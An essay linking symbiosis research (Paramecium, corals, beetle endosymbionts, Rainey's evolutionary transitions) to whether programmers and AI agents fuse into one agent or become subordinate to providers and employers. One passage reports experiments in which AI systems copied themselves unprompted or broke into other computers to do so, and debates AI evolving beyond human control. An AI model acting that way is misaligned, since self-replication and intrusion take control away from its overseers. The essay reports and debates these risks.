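Pairs of the same two kinds of organism can differ in which partner depends on the other. Minter and colleagues studied five strains of *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled pond organism, each with the green algae that live inside it. The algae make sugar from light, and the *Paramecium* supplies them with nitrogen. The researchers killed the algae in some *Paramecium* cells with chemicals and bright light, and broke open other cells with ultrasound to free the algae. They then grew each partner alone.

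| Strains | *Paramecium* alone | Algae alone |
|---|---|---|
| 186b and HA1 | Grows slowly | Grow |
| CT39 and HK1 | Declines or dies | Grow |
| Dd1 | Declines | Don't grow |

None of the five had algae that depended on a host that could live without them. This is surprising at first, because the host has more control over the relationship. It adjusts how many algae it carries to get the most sugar for the nitrogen it gives up, and it digests algae that stop producing. In earlier experiments that Sørensen and colleagues describe, the algae grew faster outside the host at every light level, while the host did better with algae whenever there was enough light. The host, which gained from the arrangement, was the partner that had become dependent on it.

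So we can't tell from one-way dependence which side is exploiting the other. Under Emerson's principle, the algae would have power here, because the host needs them more than they need it. But the host has enclosed them in a membrane, so an alga that could live in the pond can't get there. An AI agent that can work without help but can't leave its provider is in the same position.

The two strains in which both partners could live alone also grew fastest when together, which suggests that selection may favour keeping the ability to live apart. Laboratory life may have weakened that ability, since regular light and reliable care could have made living without algae less necessary. Researchers had collected two of the more dependent strains in the 1990s, and the two whose partners could live alone later, in 2006 and 2010. With only five strains, though, both patterns could be coincidence.

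### Partnerships that began as exploitation

Jeon's amoebae are unusual because someone observed the partnership form, but many other partnerships may also have started with one partner harming the other. Sørensen and colleagues cite Sachs and colleagues (2011), who used family trees of bacteria to infer how 42 beneficial symbionts began. They concluded that 32 began as parasites and 9 as helpful partners, with one case unclear.

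A large host can also exploit a smaller organism by capturing it. Law and Dieckmann (1998) modelled how this might turn into a stable partnership. The victim has to use energy to defend itself against capture, and if defence takes enough energy, it does better inside the host than outside. Both partners then gain if the victim passes directly to the host's offspring. Once that happens, the victim has little chance of getting out.

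Suppose an alga leaves 10 descendants in a pond with no predators, 4 in a pond where it must defend itself, and 6 inside a host. Living in the host gives it 2 more descendants than its outside option, the pond where it must defend itself, but 4 fewer than it left before the host arrived. A biologist who made only the first comparison would call the partnership mutually beneficial, and by the usual definition it is.

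Corals may work like this. Sørensen and colleagues report that coral algae double in number every 3 days when living freely, but every 70 to 100 days inside a coral. Inside, the algae give the coral about 95% of the sugar they make, and the coral keeps them short of nitrogen.

A partner's prospects outside the relationship can also worsen because those who stayed outside have improved. Nakajima and colleagues sealed algae, bacteria and a single-celled predator together for more than five years without adding food. Some of the algae evolved to live inside the predator. Others stayed free and adapted so well to living outside it that they outcompeted any alga that escaped. An alga that left was like a programmer who has lost no skill but whose rivals have all become faster.

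Jeon and Nakajima each mostly watched what happened in their experiments, without comparing different conditions. Sørensen and colleagues want researchers to vary conditions, such as how dangerous it is to live outside a host, to find out which ones push partners together.

### Conflict between partners that can't separate

Lynch and colleagues argue in a July 2026 preprint that partners often don't cooperate even when neither can live without the other. Their mathematical model starts with a host and a symbiont that already need each other and tracks how each then evolves.

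Selection acts on the symbiont in two opposing ways. Symbionts inside the same host compete, and those that take more from it leave more descendants. But hosts compete too, and those with generous symbionts do better. If hosts all carry the same number of symbionts, generosity wins only when the number of hosts is large enough:

*N* > *β*(2*Nm* + *K*)/*α*

Here *N* is the number of hosts, *K* is the number of symbionts in each, and *m* is the chance that a host picks up a symbiont from outside in a given generation. *α* measures how strongly a symbiont's cooperation helps its host, and *β* measures how strongly that cooperation hurts the symbiont in competition with others in the same host.

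Suppose each host carries 1,000 symbionts and *α* and *β* are equal. If symbionts pass only from parent to offspring, *m* is 0 and the symbionts evolve to be generous when there are more than 1,000 hosts. If a tenth of hosts pick up an outsider in each generation, that threshold rises to 1,250 hosts, and if four-tenths do, it rises to 5,000. If half do, the symbionts evolve to exploit their hosts no matter how many hosts there are.

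The host also evolves to get better at extracting what it needs from the symbiont. The host's and symbiont's changes can cancel out, leaving the host no better off than before they began. The host would still die without the symbiont, so a removal test would make the partnership look extremely valuable. Some biologists call a partnership "addictive" when the partners need each other but at least one has gained nothing from it.

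This model is theoretical and uses no measurements from real partners. It also assumes that whatever helps one side hurts the other, which leaves out improvements that would benefit both. Because its partners can't separate from the start, it doesn't explain how partners lose the ability to separate. Still, inheritance is central to both the model and Fisher and colleagues' results. Strict inheritance makes generosity more likely in the model, and inherited partners were the hardest for hosts to lose in Fisher and colleagues' comparison.

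### How partnerships end

Even long partnerships sometimes end. In *Experimental Sodalis infection eliminates ancient insect symbiont*, Krüsemer, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) list several ways insects lose bacteria that have supplied them with nutrients. The insect may acquire genes that let it make the nutrients itself, or switch to a diet that already contains them. A new microbe may also displace the old one.

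Krüsemer and colleagues produced this last outcome in the saw-toothed grain beetle, which inherits a bacterium that helps harden and darken its outer shell. They injected females with a different bacterium, *Sodalis praecaptivus*, which spread through their bodies and passed to about 94% of their offspring. By the third generation, all six infected beetles they examined had lost the original bacterium, while uninfected beetles had kept it.

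*Sodalis* was a much worse partner than the original bacterium. Four-fifths of control beetles survived for 80 days, but almost none of the infected ones did, and infected females produced fewer larvae. The original bacterium barely changed its gene activity when *Sodalis* arrived, perhaps because its long history inside beetles had left it unable to respond. *Sodalis* would still have to evolve to benefit the beetle before it could truly replace the original bacterium. So far, the case shows only that a harmful bacterium can displace a useful and ancient partner.

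In insects, replacement can also help the host by restoring functions that the old bacterium had lost through accumulated mutations. Skalický, Alves and colleagues (2021) report in *Endosymbiont Capture, a Repeated Process of Endosymbiont Transfer with Replacement in Trypanosomatids* that *Angomonas ambiguus*, a single-celled parasite of blowflies, has at least twice swapped its permanent bacteria for those of a related species, probably when both parasites infected the same fly. In all these cases the host still depends on having bacteria of some kind, but any particular bacterium can be replaced.

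In the most extreme known exit from a living partnership, *Monocercomonoides*, a microbe from the gut of a chinchilla, lost its mitochondria. Almost all complex cells have mitochondria or a shrunken remnant of them, but Karnkowska and colleagues (2016), in *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle*, found no trace of either in the microbe's genome. Its relatives still carry remnants, so its ancestors had mitochondria.

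*Monocercomonoides* has no mitochondria. It lives where there is little oxygen and gets its energy by breaking down sugars without them. Other cells also use mitochondria to help build iron-sulphur clusters, small structures that many essential proteins need. *Monocercomonoides* builds these clusters with different genes, which its ancestors acquired from bacteria, probably before they lost their mitochondria. They became independent of an old partner by finding another source for what it supplied, without recovering whatever ability their distant ancestors had before mitochondria, and *Monocercomonoides* still needs an animal's gut to live in.

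### Why losing a skill isn't like losing a gene

People also lose abilities they don't use, and drop work that a partner does for them. But a microbe that has lost a gene can usually get it back only from another organism, while a programmer who has forgotten how to debug can practise, ask a colleague or read a book. People who relied on AI all their lives would not pass on an inability to do without it, because each generation has to learn its skills from scratch. People can also write a skill down, so others can learn it from a good manual even after everyone who knew how to do the work is gone.

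In another way, skills are more fragile than genes. A microbe inherits its working genes, but people have to be taught skills, so a trade can lose one in a single generation if nobody trains the newcomers. By comparison, Jeon's amoebae took up to 200 generations to become dependent. Manuals only partly prevent this loss, because experts can't put everything they know into words and readers may already need some of the skill to follow the instructions.

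The speed of loss in microbes doesn't predict the speed in people either. Genes decay across a population as mutations spread, while a person's skill fades within her own lifetime for lack of practice. The silenced gene in Jeon's amoebae is a closer match, since the amoebae lost an ability without losing the gene. But those amoebae died without their bacteria, whereas Pentagon staff who lost Claude went back to Excel.

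People can also plan: a hospital can rehearse with paper forms because it expects its computers to fail one day. Natural selection can't preserve an unused ability for future use. Competition could undo some of this advantage by driving out the firms that keep up manual skills, even if every manager saw the danger.

Nguyen and colleagues' trade-off suggests measuring how much keeping a skill interferes with people's ability to use AI well. A programmer who spends an hour debugging by hand has one less hour to learn to direct an agent. If the two skills compete strongly and AI adds a great deal, she has good reason to let the old skill go. But if debugging also makes her better at checking the agent's work, she can keep both with little loss.

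Inheritance has no close counterpart in human–AI work. A programmer doesn't get her agent from a parent or pass it on to her children, and her employer can replace it overnight. Going by Fisher and colleagues' averages, a partner acquired this way should be easier to live without than an inherited one. But the tubeworm can't live without its bacteria, even though it gets them from its surroundings and not from a parent.

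## Whether a dependent pair becomes one agent

On the fusion reading, a programmer who can't work without her AI agent has become part of a larger whole. This could mean that the two form one **evolutionary individual**, a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole, so that natural selection acts on the pair. It could also mean that they form one composite agent, which pursues goals as a unit.

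A pair can reproduce as a unit without pursuing goals as a unit, and vice versa. An aphid and the bacteria it inherits come close to being one evolutionary individual because they reproduce together, but the bacteria play no part in deciding where the aphid goes. The amateurs who won a 2005 chess tournament with three computers pursued a goal together with them, but the team did not reproduce.

### What makes an evolutionary individual

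Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, describe how new individuals form: entities that could once reproduce independently come to reproduce only within a larger one. Single cells did this when they formed animals. Biologists usually look for three conditions:

- **Shared reproductive fate:** the parts leave descendants together or not at all.
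- **Inheritance of the whole's traits:** new wholes resemble the ones they came from, including in how the parts work together.
- **Low conflict:** the parts gain little by multiplying at the expense of the whole, as cancer cells do in an animal.

Natural selection can improve how groups reproduce only if they already reproduce, so it is hard to see how a group could start to become a single individual. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) argues that the environment can make groups reproduce at first, which he calls ecological scaffolding. In one of his examples, bacteria form mats around reeds in a pond. The reeds keep the mats apart, and when one mat dies, cells from another colonise the empty reed. The mats then have offspring that resemble them, although no cell has evolved any ability to reproduce a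 mat.

Rainey's colleagues mixed red and green bacteria in 60 small wells and put them through the same kind of cycle. Every 48 hours, they discarded 30 of the communities and used each of the other 30 to start two new ones. When they chose which communities to keep at random, the green bacteria, which grow faster, took over. When they kept the communities closest to an even mix, selection between communities overcame competition within them, and both colours were still there after 35 rounds.

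### From inherited phones to a worldwide AI

Rainey thinks laws and customs could do for people and AI what the wells did for the bacteria. Suppose a law required everyone to carry an AI device and required parents to copy its contents onto a new device for each child. A child would then inherit her parents' genes and an AI system that had adapted to her parents. Person–device pairs would vary, reproduce and resemble the pairs they came from, so selection could act on them. Parents already do something like this when they hand down a phone with their apps and subscriptions.

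At the start, people in this scenario could manage without their devices. Rainey expects selection on the pairs to make people dependent later, so in his argument dependence is mainly a result of becoming a unit.

One objection is that people have always had tools that affect their survival, such as hammers, and have passed the designs on. Rainey replies that a hammer can't learn from its user and respond to her. This is a good reason to expect people and AI to adapt to each other faster. But a hammer that parents had to copy for each child would meet the same formal conditions, and Rainey partly accepts this.

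In a 2025 opinion piece, Rainey and Michael Hochberg, another evolutionary biologist, raised a different possibility. The opening paragraphs, reprinted in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), describe an AI system that spreads throughout society and works as a single unit but doesn't reproduce. It might emerge through competition because it coordinates people well. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people in such a future could supply reproduction and energy while AI served as the information hub.

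Rainey and Hochberg already see early signs of this. AI influences whom people meet and which jobs they get, people train AI systems that then shape their behaviour, and people may find it harder to function without AI as they rely on it for memory and decisions. But all of this could be true without a transition. Money also affects whom people marry and what work they do, and few people could live without it.

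### Three routes, and why the first falls short

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, set stricter terms. In an autogenic transition, a lineage produces something new from within itself and later reproduces together with it. Most such products never reach the stage of reproducing together with the lineage. Language and tools, for example, changed human evolution but remained things that people use. A few products become separate lineages. The facial tumours of Tasmanian devils began as the animals' own cells and now spread from one devil to another. Rainey describes three routes by which AI might instead join the human lineage.

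| Route | What reproduces | What is missing today |
|---|---|---|
| AI that persists but doesn't reproduce | People only | Pairs that produce new pairs |
| AI lineages that reproduce and form partnerships with people | People and AI, separately at first | AI that reproduces by itself, and partners that stay together |
| AI that parents hand down to children | The person and the AI together | A reliable rule for handing it down |

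Today's large AI models fit the first route. Providers retrain and update them, so improvements accumulate, but a model and its user don't reproduce as a pair. Persistent AI can change which people do well, as farming did, without becoming part of what they pass on. If everyone used the same system, pairs wouldn't differ in their AI half, so selection couldn't act on that half.

Rainey considers a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with particular AI systems, making their reproductive success completely dependent on AI. He says this would come closer to a transition but still fall largely short of full individuality unless the pair itself reproduced. The later paper thus sets a stricter condition than the 2025 piece, which presented growing interdependence with a non-reproducing AI as a possible way to form a new individual.

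The second route resembles the origin of the complex cell, in which two independent microbes joined. Its main difficulty is conflict, because each lineage can evolve in ways that harm the other. The gap in generation times makes this worse. Lo and Zhao estimate that between 25 and 120 AI generations pass in one human generation. An AI lineage that spread faster by neglecting its human partners would go through that many rounds of selection before those partners' children replaced them. Keeping the interests of AI lineages aligned with people's would require something as strict as the inheritance that ties some bacteria to their insect hosts.

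Rainey regards the third route as the clearest candidate. Here the difficulty is keeping the inheritance intact. Suppose a family's AI system retains 95% of what it has learned from the family each time the provider updates it. After 25 updates, 28% would be left to hand down, and after 120 updates only 0.2%. Biologists estimate how much selection changes a trait in one generation with the breeder's equation:

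*R* = *h*²*S*

Here *S* is how far successful parents differ from the average, *h*² is the share of that difference their offspring inherit, and *R* is the resulting change. If the most successful families had AI systems that were 10 points more cautious than average, their children's systems would be 2.8 points more cautious after 25 updates and 0.02 points after 120. Selection on families would have very little effect after 120 updates. A provider could avoid the loss by storing what the system had learned separately from the model, so that updates did not change it.

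Rainey's confidence also seems to have fallen. In 2023 he called transitions of this kind "imminently realizable". The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that the new paper sets out conditions and doesn't predict that anyone will meet them. Others doubt that people are the sort of organism that undergoes such a transition. The last paper in Carmel and colleagues' collection on the subject, by McShea, gives four reasons to think that people have not undergone one, are not undergoing one now and probably won't soon.

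### Firms that copy themselves

Evolution doesn't have to work through families; Rainey's own example is the firm. *Cognition spaces* (2026) suggests that human–AI pairs could become a unit of selection through the spread of ideas, including ideas that don't benefit people.

Firms vary and compete, but they don't normally reproduce. A software company can open a second office, but it has to hire people and teach them how the first office works, and much gets lost. If the company's AI system contained its routines, accumulated knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions, the company could copy the system to a new city, where the system would recruit and train staff. The new firm would resemble its parent and could be copied again. Competition would then favour whichever combinations of business and AI produced the most successful copies. Rainey expects such firms to select, train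 and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

Schönfeldt develops the idea in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, arguing that AI agents could make an organisation cheap to reproduce because they can copy themselves along with what they have learned from colleagues. Firms that earned too little couldn't afford to reproduce, and closer cooperation inside a firm could give its members advantages they wouldn't have outside. The paper is a short conference abstract, and its results are preliminary and purely theoretical. Franchises already copy their routines through manuals and training, so AI would add something new only if it made the copies much more faithful or much cheaper.

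Even if firms did evolve in this way, the new individual would be the firm, not the programmer and her agent. She would hold a job in it that someone else could fill, and she could still have children whether or not the firm produced copies of itself. Each copy would inherit the firm's AI system but hire its own people. By the definition in Carmel and colleagues' paper, the people in the firm would not have gone through a transition, because they could still reproduce outside it.

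### AI that evolves without a human partner

Rainey's second route needs AI that reproduces, and some biologists worry about what such AI would do before it formed any partnership. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a warning about it in 2026. In their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry, one of the founders of the theory of major transitions, warned of a new transition in which AI would "replace or at least dominate humans". Unlike an individual formed by fusion, the new kind of individual would have no human part.

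The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks Müller, Steels and Szathmáry exaggerate how close AI is to uncontrolled evolution. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argues that current AI development is a form of domestication, because people set the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. They concede that this ability didn't come from evolution, but say it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

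Neither side's evidence supports the idea that a person and an AI become one agent. If Boudry is right, the relationship between people and AI is somewhat like that between people and sheep. Some domestic animals can hardly live without people, but a farmer and her sheep are still separate individuals. If AI did escape control, its lineages might compete with people, exploit them, ignore them or form a stable partnership with them.

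Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They would check whether a system can start new copies, pass on information such as memories and code, vary it, undergo selection among the variants, and reach outside resources such as cloud computers. A coding agent can already meet several of these criteria if it keeps a memory file, rewrites its own instructions and uses a browser. But the provider and its customers usually decide which versions continue, so by these criteria it's still much closer to a domestic animal than a wild one.

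### When two parts pursue one goal

The programmer and her agent could form one goal-directed agent without any of this. Philosophers have approached the question by asking whether a person's mind can include things outside her head and whether a group can have a mind of its own.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers took the first approach in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because he always has it with him, can easily consult it, trusts what it contains without checking, and accepted each entry when he wrote it down.

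A coding agent meets some of these conditions but not others. A programmer who submits the agent's code without reading it trusts the agent much as Otto trusts his notebook, while one who checks every line treats it as an outside source. So by the test of automatic trust, the careless programmer has the more extended mind. But she has never accepted the code as Otto accepted his entries, because she hasn't read it, and an outage can take the agent away. Even if the coding agent did count as part of her mind, she would be one agent with a larger mind, and the two would not form a new agent.

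In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit count a group as an agent if it has something like beliefs and goals and acts on them consistently. They also show that a group can reach conclusions its members reject. Suppose a programmer and an AI release a new feature only if customers need it and the code is safe. The programmer decides the first question and the AI decides the second. If the programmer thinks customers need the feature but the code is unsafe, while the AI thinks the code is safe but customers don't need the feature, the pair will release a feature that each of them would have rejected.

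| | Do customers need it? | Is the code safe? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer's view | Yes | No | No |
| The agent's assessment | No | Yes | No |
| The pair, with each deciding its own question | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The programmer and the agent would each hold the feature back if deciding alone, but together they release it. This is a simple case of a pair having an aim that neither member has. The pair keeps this aim only if the programmer accepts the division of labour. If she overrules the agent whenever she disagrees, the pair does what she wants and she is using the agent as a tool.

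One strange release isn't enough to show that the pair is a single agent, so two further tests help. The first is whether the pair corrects for disturbances as a unit. Suppose an outside service changes overnight and payments start to fail. The AI drafts three repairs, the programmer sees that one would break a promise to a client, and the AI then finds a fault in the repair she prefers. Each is adjusting to the other to keep the work on track. If the AI had repaired everything while she slept, the correction would have been the AI's alone.

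The second test is whether the goal survives the replacement of a part. A court can keep to its precedents after all its judges have been replaced, which suggests that its commitments don't belong to any one of them. But failing this test doesn't rule out agency, because a person is certainly an agent and wouldn't survive the replacement of her brain.

An AI agent's lack of goals wouldn't rule out a composite agent, because a whole can have goals that its parts lack, just as a person has goals that no single brain cell has. But it might be the basis for an objection from Boudry's *What Does AI Want?*, which distinguishes the lasting drives of evolved creatures from the narrow, temporary targets of AI systems, and says that AI systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them. If this is true, then when a person and an AI system appear to share a goal, the goal is more likely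 to have come from the person.

#### A stricter test of shared thinking

Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, also separates the evolutionary question from the cognitive one, and argues that a person and an AI system could become one evolutionary individual without thinking as one. For Shi, parts form a cognitive individual when they jointly maintain and revise a picture of events. Shi describes five levels of integration:

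1. **Instrumental use:** the person can drop the AI without changing how she normally thinks.
2. **Scaffolding:** the AI organises or retrieves information for her, but she keeps the goals and judges the results.
3. **Recurrent coupling:** each regularly shapes what the other does next, in routines that last.
4. **Partial integration:** shared records make what the pair does next depend on its history, and each corrects some of the other's errors.
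5. **Constitutive integration:** the two jointly maintain a record of events over time, can use it for many purposes, and can revise it in line with the person's goals.

Shi considers the second level common, the third emerging and the fourth possible in some agents and workflows. Nobody has established that the fifth occurs. A satellite navigation system can become indispensable and still be only a scaffold, because it plays no part in the driver's memory of where she has been or why.

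Researchers could test for the fifth level by checking whether correcting an agent's record changes how the programmer later remembers a project, whether her recollections change the record, and whether she and the agent both then use the revised version in planning and conversation. An effect in one direction wouldn't be enough, since reading an old diary can also change what someone remembers.

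Shi's definition is biased toward the person, because it requires the shared record to serve her goals and requires her to keep authorship and control. A pair perfectly united in pursuing the AI's aims would not meet it. A pair could therefore fail at the fifth level either because the two are loosely connected or because they are closely connected in a way the definition excludes.

*Vibe-Creation* (2026) requires much less. It claims that people and generative AI already form a "Third Entity", because a person's intention changes as she works with the system, and her new prompts then change what it produces. Many programmers do discover what they want by seeing what an agent builds. But two colleagues can also change each other's minds in conversation and still have separate goals.

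### The programmer and her agent

Suppose the programmer and her agent are halfway through rebuilding a payment system when the provider withdraws the model. She moves the code, tests and project notes to another company's agent and continues.

| Test | Result for the programmer and her agent |
|---|---|
| **One evolutionary individual?** | |
| They leave descendants only together | No. She can have children without the agent, and the provider can copy the agent without her |
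| New pairs inherit the old pair's traits | Rarely. A colleague may copy her notes and instructions, but the provider determines most of what the agent does |
| Conflict between them is low | Partly. Both do well if the project succeeds, but the provider can profit from changes that make her job harder |
| **One goal-directed agent?** | |
| The pair has a goal that neither part has alone | Sometimes, if they divide decisions and she lets the result stand |
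| It corrects for disturbance as a unit | Often, within a project |
| The goal survives the replacement of a part | Often, but the employer may be what preserves it |

The change of provider makes the first claim look even weaker. She has taken on a new partner from outside, and the old pair has left no descendants. Even if partnerships between programmers and agents did reproduce, little would keep the partners' interests aligned, because programmers can change agents many times in a career, and frequent changes of partner favoured exploitation in Lynch and colleagues' model of symbionts.

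The second claim seems stronger at first. If the new agent reads the notes, runs the tests and carries on with the same plan, something has survived the loss of the old agent, but it could be the programmer's own intention. If she then leaves too and the project changes direction under a colleague, the goal was probably hers. If the project continues unchanged, neither of the original partners is there to hold the goal, and the most likely holder is the company that signed the contract for the payment system. List and Pettit would readily call that company an agent.

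A freelancer building her own product with an agent would be a cleaner test, because no employer would keep the goal in place. Suppose the product's aims grew out of their joint work, she wouldn't have chosen them alone, and their notes and division of decisions kept both her and any new agent to those aims. She could then fairly claim to be part of a composite agent, at least while the project lasted. Most coding work today is far from this, because a person or company sets the goal beforehand and can change it at will.

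### What dependence and exit costs can indicate

Dependence isn't enough to make an evolutionary individual. The tubeworm dies without its bacteria, but each new worm has to find its own, so the two don't reproduce as a unit. Dependence isn't necessary either. Rainey's red and green bacteria could each grow alone, yet selection acted on their communities. In his story about inherited devices, people in the first generation could put theirs down at any time.

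One party can depend on another without the two forming a single goal-directed agent. A patient can depend on a dialysis machine for her life without sharing any goal with it. Conversely, two programmers who could each finish a project alone may still work as one team, with joint plans and a habit of catching each other's mistakes. A skilled programmer and an AI agent that can work independently could do the same. So if people and AI ever form composite agents, the first may include people who could easily have worked alone.

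When a working relationship becomes harder to leave, that is weak evidence for either claim. Rainey expects partners to become more dependent once selection acts on them together, so leaving should get harder if a transition is under way. But leaving also gets harder when rivals adopt AI, employers require it or skills fade. Suppose leaving would get harder in 90% of cases if a pair were fusing and in 80% if it weren't. Seeing it get harder should then raise a 1% estimate of the chance of fusion to only about 1.1%.

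A dependent pair may still be one agent even if leaving becomes easier. If the programmer practises and regains her skill, she can leave more easily, but she and the AI agent may plan and correct their work together exactly as before. If a new law lets her take the project's memory to another provider, she can leave the first provider more easily, and whatever the pair had built up becomes more likely to survive the move.

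It helps to distinguish losing AI from losing a particular partner. Suppose a programmer completes 20 tasks a month with her usual agent, 19 with an equally capable one from another company, and 12 alone. Her usual agent also completes 19 with another programmer of equal skill. She would lose 8 tasks a month by giving up AI, but only 1 of them depends on this particular pairing. If both swaps instead cut output to 12 and it stayed there for months, the two would have something that neither could take elsewhere. That could be a shared way of pursuing goals, or undocumented code that only the two of them can handle.

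## When dependence becomes subordination

A programmer might be unable to work without her AI agent and still not be anyone's subordinate. Similarly, a bakery with electric ovens can't bake during a power cut, but nobody thinks the baker is subordinate to electricity.

Unlike electricity itself, the company that supplies the baker has aims of its own. If it were free to cut off any customer for any reason, it could disconnect her for complaining about it to a newspaper. In many countries the law forbids this and requires the company to supply anyone who pays, charge published prices and give notice before disconnecting someone. The baker still needs just as much electricity under these rules, but she has much less reason to fear the company. To show that a dependent person is also subordinate, we have to identify a party with aims of its own and ask what it can do to that person.

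### Power that someone can use at will

Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, call this kind of power domination. They think a person is free only if she doesn't live at someone else's mercy, as a slave does even under a kind master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes a theory that the political philosopher Frank Lovett published in 2010. In Lovett's theory, one party dominates another if three conditions hold:

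- **Dependence:** the weaker party would lose a lot by leaving the relationship.
- **Unequal power:** the stronger party can affect the weaker one's choices more than the reverse.
- **Power used at will:** no reliable rules, procedures or goals, known to everyone concerned, limit what the stronger party does.

The law protects the baker by removing the third condition. A programmer has less protection from an AI provider if the provider's terms of service are the only rules, because the provider wrote them and can usually change them.

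Lovett argued that even unfair rules can reduce domination. He imagined a powerful group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The other groups are still badly off, but they now know what the powerful can do to them. By this standard, an employer that publishes a harsh output target, with fixed penalties and a real right of appeal, dominates its programmers less than one whose managers decide case by case. Philip Pettit's standard is stricter. He thinks power stops dominating people only when they have some control over it, which the programmers might get through a union or employment law.

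Lovett has since dropped the condition of unequal power. Andreas Schmidt persuaded him with the example of two equally good gunslingers, either of whom could kill the other at any moment. Something similar could happen at a company where only one engineer can keep the payment system running. The company could ruin her by firing her, and she could ruin it by quitting. So when neither side can leave, both may be unsafe even if their power is equal.

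#### Power that nobody uses

Republicans, like Emerson, hold that a party can have power it never uses. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for her political views but lets her speak freely at election time. She can speak only because the employer permits it, so the employer still dominates her. Pettit's test is whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

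Some critics reply that this makes domination too common. A strong man could hurt most of the people he meets, and a nurse could harm her patients, but we don't usually say that either dominates anyone. These critics would count only actual or attempted interference as domination. But this definition misses people who give in early to avoid trouble. Suppose a programmer lets her agent write code that she would rather write herself, because she has seen her manager dismiss a colleague who wouldn't use it. The manager has never threatened her, but his power has already changed what she does. Unlike the manager, the strong man and the nurse would probably face punishment for harming anyone.

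Pettit also argues that power over trivial choices doesn't make someone unfree. A provider that can change the agent's typeface therefore doesn't dominate her, but one that can end her livelihood might. He distinguishes power a party has now from power it might gain later. A provider that could close her account tomorrow has power over her today, however unlikely it is to do so. An AI system that might one day run her company doesn't have that power yet, and how much she should worry depends on how likely it is to gain it.

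Domination in this sense is broader than subordination, which also requires the stronger party to set the other's goals and terms. A provider that could ruin a programmer but leaves her alone dominates her without subordinating her. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, uses "subordination" differently, to mean that one person ranks below another. He thinks only people can be someone's superiors, so a programmer could be subordinate to her manager but not to a company or an AI system. He also thinks ranking below someone is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, when a person can easily escape it.

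### Whether cheap exit is enough

Republican philosophers disagree about how much protection people get from being able to leave. Taylor, in *Exit Left*, recommends exit as the answer to abusive spouses, tyrannical bosses and corrupt politicians, and argues that governments should promote competition and give people the information and money they need to get out. The Niskanen Center's *Commercial Republicanism* traces the idea to Adam Smith, who observed that a tradesman with a thousand customers is "not absolutely dependent upon any one of them". Lovett's 2010 theory similarly implies that a worker who could easily find another job just as good would probably depend too little on her employer to be dominated.

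*Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* argues that employers dominate workers even when workers can easily leave a particular firm, and even when a basic income would let them stop working altogether. Nineteenth-century labour republicans made a related complaint that workers with no land or tools of their own could choose which boss to work for but had to work for one.

The disagreement matters for programmers because they may find it easy to change employers but hard to find one that doesn't require AI. If ten firms all insist on coding agents and set the same output target, a programmer who can move freely between them can get away from a spiteful manager but still can't refuse to use an agent. She can refuse all ten firms only if she has a way to earn a living without AI.

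It isn't obvious that anyone dominates her. Each firm may require AI agents only because its rivals do. Some philosophers would call this structural domination, in which laws, markets or customs leave people with no acceptable way to refuse. Pettit and Lovett insist that only an agent, such as a person or a company, can dominate. On their view, the market gives employers power over her but doesn't itself dominate her. Her practical problem is the same on either view, but the remedies may differ. A rule against unfair dismissal restrains an individual employer, but it may take a law covering the whole trade to change what every firm has to do to survive.

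Being able to leave with little loss also limits a stronger party's power, but it doesn't give the weaker party a say. If a programmer earns 90 units and could earn 88 elsewhere, her employer can impose changes that leave her up to 2 units worse off before she would gain by leaving. If she could earn only 60 elsewhere, that limit rises to 30. She doesn't help decide the changes in either case, although, as Hirschman saw, an employer has more reason to listen to someone who could leave.

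Leaving can also become harder over time. Pettit considers people who lose the use of their hard-earned skills because a new technology has made them redundant. These people may have to accept contracts that put them under someone else's power, even though nobody set out to harm them. He thinks the state should give them enough resources that others can't take advantage of their position.

### Four signs of subordination

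Anyone trying to find out whether a person is subordinate, and to whom, can look for four signs.

- **Who sets and revises the goals?** The best evidence comes from disagreements, because they reveal whose decision stands.
- **Who can replace whom?** One can compare how long each party would need to find a substitute, and how much worse the substitute would be.
- **Who controls the entry and training of new partners?** A party that chooses the newcomers and decides what they learn can shape the relationship for years.
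- **What does a refusal cost?** If nobody refuses, the contract and the treatment of people in similar jobs can show what would happen to someone who did.

The table applies these signs to a programmer employed by a software company, with each possible superior in its own column.

| Sign | The AI agent | The provider | The employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets her goals | Suggests steps, which she can reject | Limits what the agent will do, but rarely decides what she works on | Assigns her projects and sets her output target |
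| Can replace her | Can't choose another user | Can lose one customer and hardly notice | Can hire someone else or give more of her work to agents |
| Controls new partners | No control | Decides which models to train and which to withdraw | Hires and trains her colleagues and chooses their tools |
| Makes refusal costly | She loses its help with a task | She loses access if she rejects its terms | She may lose her job |

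Her employer is the clearest superior, since it shows all four signs. If she has good offers elsewhere, she may not be subordinate even to her employer. The provider has considerable power over her, mostly through its decisions about the model, but it doesn't run her working day. The agent shows none of the signs. A freelancer would have no employer, and her clients would set most of her goals, so the provider might be the party she had most reason to fear.

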